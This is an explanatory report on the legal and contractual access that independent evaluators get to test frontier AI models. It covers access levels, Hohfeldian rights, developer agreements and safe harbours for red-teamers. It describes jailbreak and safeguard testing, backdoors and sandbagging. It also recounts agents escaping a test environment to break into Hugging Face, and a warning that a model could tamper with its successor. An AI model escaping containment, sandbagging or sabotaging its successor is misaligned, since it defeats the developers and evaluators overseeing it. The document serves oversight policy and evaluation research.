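# Legal Rights of Access for Independent Evaluators of AI Systems

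## What an outside evaluator needs, and what the law gives by default

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company that trains and controls the model is its developer, which EU law calls the provider. Developers test their own models, and outsiders now test them too, including government institutes, university researchers and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. METR measures how far a model can get with long tasks on its own, and Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. Most leading models run only on servers that their developers control, so an outsider can test them in depth only if the developer agrees or a law requires it to give access. Few laws affect this access, and most of them are recent.

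### What an evaluation consumes

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, describes four kinds. A dangerous capability assessment tests whether a model could help with large-scale harm, for example by automating cyberattacks, before safety measures are added. A propensity assessment looks for unwanted behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. Safeguard testing tries to get past the model's refusals and filters. A human uplift evaluation measures how much further a malicious person gets with a real harmful task when the model helps. An audit, by contrast, checks whether a developer meets a stated standard, and some auditors never interact with a model.

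Independence is harder to define. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the equipment. They must also be able to run and repeat tests, and their organisation must last long enough to keep doing so. In a joint exercise of national AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record shows that Kenya ran a model.

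An evaluator of a closed model depends on the developer for nearly everything, starting with the right version of the model. The public product has safeguards, so when it declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore ask for a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Information from the developer can resolve some of the same doubts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who can read the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, may find that one of those instructions explains the failure.

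Outside evaluators usually have little time. Before OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with the company on five business days. It cut the scope of its assessment and got four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators' working conditions, 20 business days or more are often necessary. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

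Evaluators also need compute, the processing power that tests run on. METR has disclosed that it does not pay for all the compute it uses on AI companies' products, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Adan and colleagues classify computing credits from a provider as giving the evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. This is an argument for legally requiring companies to supply compute, since an evaluator has less reason to please a company that has no choice about supplying it.

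Outside evaluators also need engineering help, which is easy to overlook. Often only the developer's staff can keep the test connection running, raise the query limit or explain an odd log entry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026, it offered resources ranging from source code and model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) to discussions with the engineers responsible.

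A single investigation can face several shortages at once. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of an outside investigation that followed. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report.

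Charnock and colleagues doubt that more of one resource can make up for too little of another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, is very hard to find from a model's outputs even for someone who has the whole training dataset. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off between resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing jobs, and varied how deep into the model each probe could reach, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than depth. Depth was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four open language models, the first hidden layer available to the probe accounted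 for most of the probe's performance.

For some questions, then, depth of access can be traded against other resources, such as compute. The exact rate should be treated cautiously, because two of the three experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, and "compute" there meant the size of the probe, not the compute needed to run a frontier model. Still, a law that specifies only how deeply an evaluator may inspect a system omits things that some tests need more than depth.

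### Three levels of access

An evaluator with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access opens up the model's internals, which are its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input). Grey-box access lies between the two. Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access with information and time to get three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

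| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box access, minimal information | Query the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters off | System prompt; sensitive topics in the training data; safeguards and their measured performance; brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
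| 2. Grey-box access, substantial information | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data; change how it picks words; see the probability of each output token (a word or part of one) | Settings in use when the model runs; detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3. White-box access, comprehensive information | Read and alter activations; retrain toward any objective; inspect the filters directly | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

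At level 1, an evaluator might ask whether the model, with its refusals removed and the filters off, gives working instructions for breaking into a certain kind of server. Getting such instructions settles the question, but failing to get them is much weaker evidence, because the evaluator may have asked badly and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

With Level 2 access, an evaluator can test whether retraining the model on a modest set of examples would bring out a skill that prompting had missed. Level 2 also helps with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.9999 to the power 30,000, or about 5%. If the interface also returns the probability of each token in a text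 that the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can multiply those probabilities to get the probability of that exact wording after a single pass.

At level 3 an evaluator can investigate whether a model is deliberately doing badly because it has recognised a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A weak model and a strong one that is holding back can produce identical answers, but their activations may differ. The evidence that deeper access helps is encouraging but uneven. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only query access missed. They also cite work in which white-box lie detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. One of OpenAI's November agreements comes close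 to this, as staff from the research company Goodfire are to analyse models at OpenAI during training runs.

The labels have not settled either. Charnock and colleagues put the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning at level 1, whereas Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the same three levels, put both at level 2. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, puts helpful-only versions in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and company documents. A statute or contract that promised "black-box access" without defining it would leave the parties to argue over whether it covered the helpful-only version, which capability testers most want.

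### The default legal position

Without a special contract or statute, an outsider can demand none of this. The developer owns the model, or at least holds the only copies of the weights and can keep them secret. Everyone else uses the model under terms of service that the developer writes and can usually change. A tester who breaks those terms or gets round a technical block may face a closed account or even a claim under computer-misuse law. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access as often black-box only and dependent on the developer's discretion. No general rule prevents a developer from refusing a request to test, or from answering it after the model is on sale. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and inspect them, subject to the licence.

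American law has so far done little to change this. New York launched a state-run testing programme in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists and a share of a $500 million computing partnership, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. California passed two laws in September on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists federal bills on audits and pre-release evaluations, none of which had become law. Illinois goes further and will require yearly compliance audits from 2028, though these need not include testing the model. Meanwhile, the companies "have all the bargaining power", the former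 OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR.

The European Union comes closer to a rule on access. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, to evaluate those models and test them adversarially. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter includes commitments on access for outside evaluators. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply with the Act. As of August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.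 The Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying a level. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", but their interpretation does not bind the Commission.

### Four things that "a right to test" can mean

People who call for a "right of access" may mean different things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four legal positions that people commonly call rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* (2005) defines them briefly.

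A **liberty**, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty not to do something. If a developer's terms allow safety testing through an ordinary account, a researcher is at liberty to test but has no guarantee of being able to. Hohfeld's example was a shrimp salad whose owners tell a guest he may eat it if he can, without agreeing not to interfere. The guest does no wrong by eating the salad, but the owners can hold on to the dish without wronging him. Similarly, a developer can permit testing and still set a query limit too low for any serious test.

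A **claim-right** puts a duty on someone else to let the holder do something. SecureBio had a claim to the fifth day if the five days that OpenAI agreed with it were a binding term, but not if they were only a plan.

A **power** is the ability to change someone's rights or duties, for example by imposing a duty on them. If a statute required a developer to open its model within ten days of a request from an accredited evaluator, the evaluator would hold a power, because the developer would have no duty to open the model until the request arrived. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving evaluators who work inside a company a mechanism for requesting more access once a review has begun. That mechanism is a power if the company has to agree to a proper request. If the company may decline, the evaluator can only ask for access, as almost anyone already can.

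An **immunity** is a protection that someone else has no power to remove. A law that voided any contract term against good-faith safety testing would create one, because the researcher would keep the liberty to test even if the developer rewrote its terms. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testing within set conditions will not lead to lawsuits or account bans. If it is only a company's promise, and the company may withdraw it for future tests, the researcher has a liberty for now but no immunity.

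Ownership normally gives the developer the liberty to run its model, a claim that others keep out, the power to let them in, and immunity from outsiders changing any of these. The evaluator starts with whatever liberty the terms of service leave.

### Informing and facilitating

Two further duties can accompany a right of access. A duty to inform means telling someone that a right or an access route exists and how to use it. A duty to facilitate means taking the steps and supplying the resources that make the right usable.

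To compare the duties, suppose a law entitles accredited evaluators to test a helpful-only version of every new frontier model for 20 business days before release. Under a duty to inform, the developer has to tell them that a model is coming, which version they can have, where to apply and by what date. Clear and timely notice satisfies this duty, even if the evaluators then find that they cannot pay for the computing power.

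Under a duty to facilitate, the developer must provide a working connection, enough query capacity, the documents that the tests depend on and an engineer who answers messages. If the connection fails for 12 of the 20 days, the developer is in breach, even if everybody understood the right. But a developer with only this duty might help the two or three organisations it already knows and tell no one else about the scheme.

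The duty to inform and the duty to facilitate can overlap. Instructions for connecting to the test version are information, but it may also be impossible to start a test without them. A workable way to sort such cases is to ask what would count as a breach. Failing to tell the evaluator something breaches the duty to inform. If the evaluator knows exactly what to do and still can't do it, someone has breached the duty to facilitate.

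A duty to inform helps people most when they hold what Hohfeld calls powers, because a power has no effect until its holder uses it. A duty to facilitate gives its beneficiary what *Rights* calls a positive right, an entitlement to a good or service rather than to non-interference. Satisfying a positive right costs money, so a legislator has to say who pays, and it need not be the developer. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US agency NTIA saw a role for government in facilitating access for researchers and other independent evaluators.

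What an evaluator can do about a breach also depends on whom the developer owes the duty to. If the law makes it a duty to the evaluator, the evaluator has a claim and might go to court over a missing document or a failed connection. If the developer owes the duty only to a regulator, the evaluator can complain to the regulator and wait, possibly until after the model's release.

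## Access granted by contract or voluntary pledge

Most in-depth testing of closed frontier models happens because a developer has agreed to it. The developer picks an evaluator, and the two sign an agreement that specifies which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, and what it may publish. In Hohfeld's terms, the developer uses its power as owner to give that evaluator a few claims, and has a large say in what they are.

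*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's own arrangements. Some outside laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model. Other outsiders only review OpenAI's methods, and experts in fields such as biology try the model on their own tasks and score how much it helped. OpenAI chose a review of methods for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. The experiment under review tested whether a malicious person could retrain the models for biological or cyber attacks, and few organisations outside the big AI companies can run such a test. The reviewers read OpenAI's methods and evidence, and OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Reviewers with this kind of access can't learn what a different experiment would have shown, though they can find flaws in the one that was run.

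### What each term lets the developer control

The developer decides who gets access, sometimes person by person. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, lists the conditions of a six-week pilot that the two organizations agreed to in November 2026. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to screen outsiders who will work near its trade secrets. If the two sides disagree about the conditions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms name no arbiter outside OpenAI.

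The developer also chooses which version of the model evaluators get. By default, OpenAI gives them models it intends to release, and it supplies helpful-only versions and non-public information when a test needs them. For GPT-5, testers in biosafety and cybersecurity got versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's raw reasoning. Transluce may ask for more access as its pilot goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce therefore holds no power over access in Hohfeld's sense. It did win the right to report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

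How much time evaluators have to test a model depends on the release date, which the developer sets. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model goes public. A contract that grants a fixed number of days of access helps only if the developer starts that access early enough before release.

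One clause in the excerpts OpenAI published from its agreements defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator bound by that clause alone could not tell readers what conditions it had worked under. Evaluators also keep some information confidential by choice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which METR applies to its relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as to model access. Outsiders therefore can't assume they know everyone an evaluator works with.

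The rules on publication follow from how the contract defines confidential information. Under one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, a researcher may publish non-commercial work on a version that OpenAI has released, but needs written approval to publish results from an unreleased version. Suppose an evaluator finds that a helpful-only version gives usable instructions for growing a pathogen, while the public version refuses. OpenAI doesn't release the helpful-only version, so the evaluator would need approval to publish the more important half of the finding. The same excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Another excerpt requires written approval before any publication and lists no grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. The company says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has let METR, Apollo Research and the security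 firm Irregular publish theirs. The excerpts seem to come from more than one contract, so an evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, but whether an assessor gets another contract might. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's new auditor laws, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators admit to watching their words because they hope the companies will invite them again. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted.

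Neither OpenAI's excerpts nor Transluce's list of terms includes a termination clause. A developer has little need for one, because a six-week pilot ends by itself and the developer has no obligation to renew it. Transluce and OpenAI say they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### Agreements with government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, but they too have tested closed models by agreement. CAISI, under an earlier name, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. From May 2025, UK AISI tried to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse in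 ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement. The institute worked on a weekly schedule and had tools that are not available to the public. Repeated testing is valuable because the developer can fix a weakness and the testers can then try to bypass the safeguards again.

A government institute doesn't depend on the developer's fees, so it has less to lose from an unwelcome report than a small nonprofit does. But it still wants access to the next model. If a developer stopped granting access voluntarily, the institute would have to rely on whatever statutory powers its government has.

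### METR's access, from o3 to Hugging Face

METR's dealings with OpenAI show how much access can change without a change in the law. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. It said that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that o3's outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). The two accounts are compatible because METR had the right model but too little time to find its limits.

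A year later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models that they used only internally, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about the risks of AI agents inside the companies. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary, METR wrote each company a private report. Each company approved which of its non-public evidence could go into the public report, but had no editorial control over the rest.

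For the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices, mainly from records of what the agents had done. They couldn't query the main model, whereas METR had been able to question o3 and work out a score. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that OpenAI first planned for two days and that the work grew to six over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. Because there was far more to read than the three researchers could manage, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output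 was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The researchers could reconstruct an actual incident, so in that respect they saw much more than METR had seen of o3. But they saw less in another respect, because they couldn't put the model back in the same situation to learn what would have made it act differently.

The two nonprofits said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments but, apart from redacting non-public information, had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave. In an unusually frank admission, they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No rule on editorial control would have prevented this effect, because OpenAI didn't have to ask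 for anything.

### The pledges of September 2026

The break-in strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by prompting a model.

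Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development of advanced models. He pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI then published four areas it wanted assessors to study and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

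Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator that month. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which is planned to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this relationship alongside an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The more than 200 researchers who signed the letter also asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

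On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has little legal force. Because a company can choose an auditor instead of an evaluator, and an auditor doesn't need access to a model, the company could keep this promise by having a firm check its paperwork.

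None of these promises gave a particular evaluator a legal claim. Altman didn't say which organisation would get employee-like access, to which systems or from what date, so no evaluator could point to a term that OpenAI had broken. Evaluators would have such a claim only if the companies signed contracts, and the negotiations soon became difficult over publication.

Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The remedies under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

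Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it did reserve the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only its usual right to redact confidential information, not the right to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

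The dispute is hard to settle through careful wording because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk. For example, knowing how much a model speeds up a company's own research is useful to a competitor, but it is also central to judging whether development might become uncontrollable.

### What the companies have signed since

Anthropic's agreement with METR became public on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it is part of a three-tier scheme. In the lowest tier, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may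 challenge in public. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it announced, has less access than METR.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are best known. The terms come from Reuters, Transluce and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with details from three news reports: UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

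| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams can; not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints that bear on agreed claims about agreed models | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected alignment tests and transcripts |
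| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require redactions | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence shown | Own report, but with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
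| Explaining the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The concession in the last row may be the most useful one the evaluators won. Apollo Research calls it "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI hides something important, readers can at least learn that something is missing. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, although it may still do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

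In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In October the company had spoken of narrowly defined redactions, but METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

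OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four agreements as a first step but notes that none covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For its first assessment, METR is looking for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consultancy than outside scrutiny. OpenAI responded to the criticism in a statement to NPR, whose story HeadTopics reposted, saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

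The limits on conversation may do more harm than they seem to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the same NPR story that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week, which could point Apollo to the right logs. But if Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI doesn't confirm the remark, Apollo can't publish it.

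Employees also need to feel safe enough to make such remarks. In October OpenAI dismissed three of them for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". All three had been closely involved in the work on the Hugging Face report, and all three criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said that close work with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work, according to CNBC (2026). Public statements don't settle which account is right, but either way, an employee who has watched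 the dispute has a reason to say less to an evaluator.

### Voluntary access compared with a legal duty

Voluntary access can begin much sooner than access required by law. METR's staff had desks and laptops at Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's essay, while the audits that Illinois will require don't begin until 2028. Contracts are also easy to adjust. OpenAI could extend two days to six when the Hugging Face researchers needed them, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review. If a statute had fixed the number of days or the tier of access, changing either would have required an amendment or a regulator with the discretion to vary it.

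The argument from trust is that people cooperate better when nobody is forcing them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A law that makes a company hand over documents can hardly make an engineer volunteer the awkward details they leave out. But OpenAI did less than it had promised even though it had no law to comply with. Unlike O'Shaughnessy, Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show.

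Voluntary access lets the developer choose the evaluator and much of what gets evaluated. It can pick a friendly evaluator, or pick an excellent one and have it study a question unlikely to turn up anything damaging. The second approach is harder to detect, because everything in the resulting report may be accurate. A developer with something to hide can also decline to give access, so the public may learn least about the companies that most need evaluation.

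Evaluators also depend on developers, and only partly for money. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for work such as the Hugging Face investigation, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It can afford to refuse developers' money, but it can't do its work without their models, and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff while the companies have thousands. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

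Anthropic thinks that in the long run evaluations should be funded from pooled or government sources. A pool would help a firm like Accenture more than METR, because it would replace the developer's fee but still let the developer decide which evaluators to invite back. Only a legal duty to admit evaluators would take that decision away from the developer. California has asked a group of experts whether to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Until a legislature does so, the developer can let an agreement lapse and the evaluator has no legal ground to object.

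## Protecting evaluators from lawsuits and account bans

A researcher without an agreement with a developer can still open an ordinary account and test the same model the public uses. This often breaks the developer's terms of service, because testers try to get outputs that those terms forbid. The developer can then close the account and may be able to sue.

### What a tester risks

The most likely penalty for evaluators is a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It keeps most of these cases anonymous but describes one involving the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning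 or refund. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), he opened two more accounts after two bans and finished the project.

The threat of a ban also affects what researchers study. One team testing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. Longpre et al. concluded from informal discussions with colleagues that some researchers choose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or share their findings only with people they know. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who had given up on such research, so they may have underestimated the effect.

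Breach of contract is the legal claim that most easily covers ordinary prompting. Users agree to the developer's usage policy when they accept its terms, so a tester who gets a chatbot to write hate speech may break the contract without using any technical trick. It is less clear what the developer could recover, since it would probably have to show that a few prompts had caused it a loss. Longpre and colleagues document suspensions, but they describe lawsuits over this kind of testing mainly as something researchers fear. Some terms encourage that fear. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

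Computer-misuse law is harder to apply. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and many violations are also crimes. Courts have not settled whether a tester who logs in normally exceeds authorised access by typing something that the terms forbid. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could try such a claim, though they call the legal analysis of adversarial prompts complicated. The claim looks weak against ordinary prompting, since the developer has invited account holders to send prompts and its own system answers them. It looks stronger against a tester who returns under another name after a ban, because the developer has expressly withdrawn permission. Developers may make the argument in either case. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's copyright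 suit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for "good-faith security research". The policy doesn't stop a developer from suing, and a test for racial bias might not count as security research.

### The 2024 copyright ruling

The remaining legal risk comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already had one. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias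 in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the Register to widen the proposed exemption to other harmful outputs.

The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office to stress the value of such research. Opponents called the request far too broad. The groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would cover disc players and televisions that contain AI.

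The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that in October 2024 the Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian adopted her advice in full. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She advised against the exemption because, after reviewing the researchers' techniques one at a time, she found on the evidence before her that section 1201 was not what hindered their work.

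| What the tester does | Does section 1201 apply? | The Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Writes jailbreak prompts | Probably not | Safety filters don't ask for a password or anything like it, and the system seems to process a jailbreak as it would any other prompt |
| Opens a new account after a ban, or uses a colleague's | No | The tester enters valid login details, which most federal district courts don't treat as circumvention |
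| Spaces out queries to avoid a usage limit | Probably not | Waiting is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it |
| Rotates internet addresses to avoid a usage limit | Probably not, though the evidence was thin | At least one court has rejected a similar claim |
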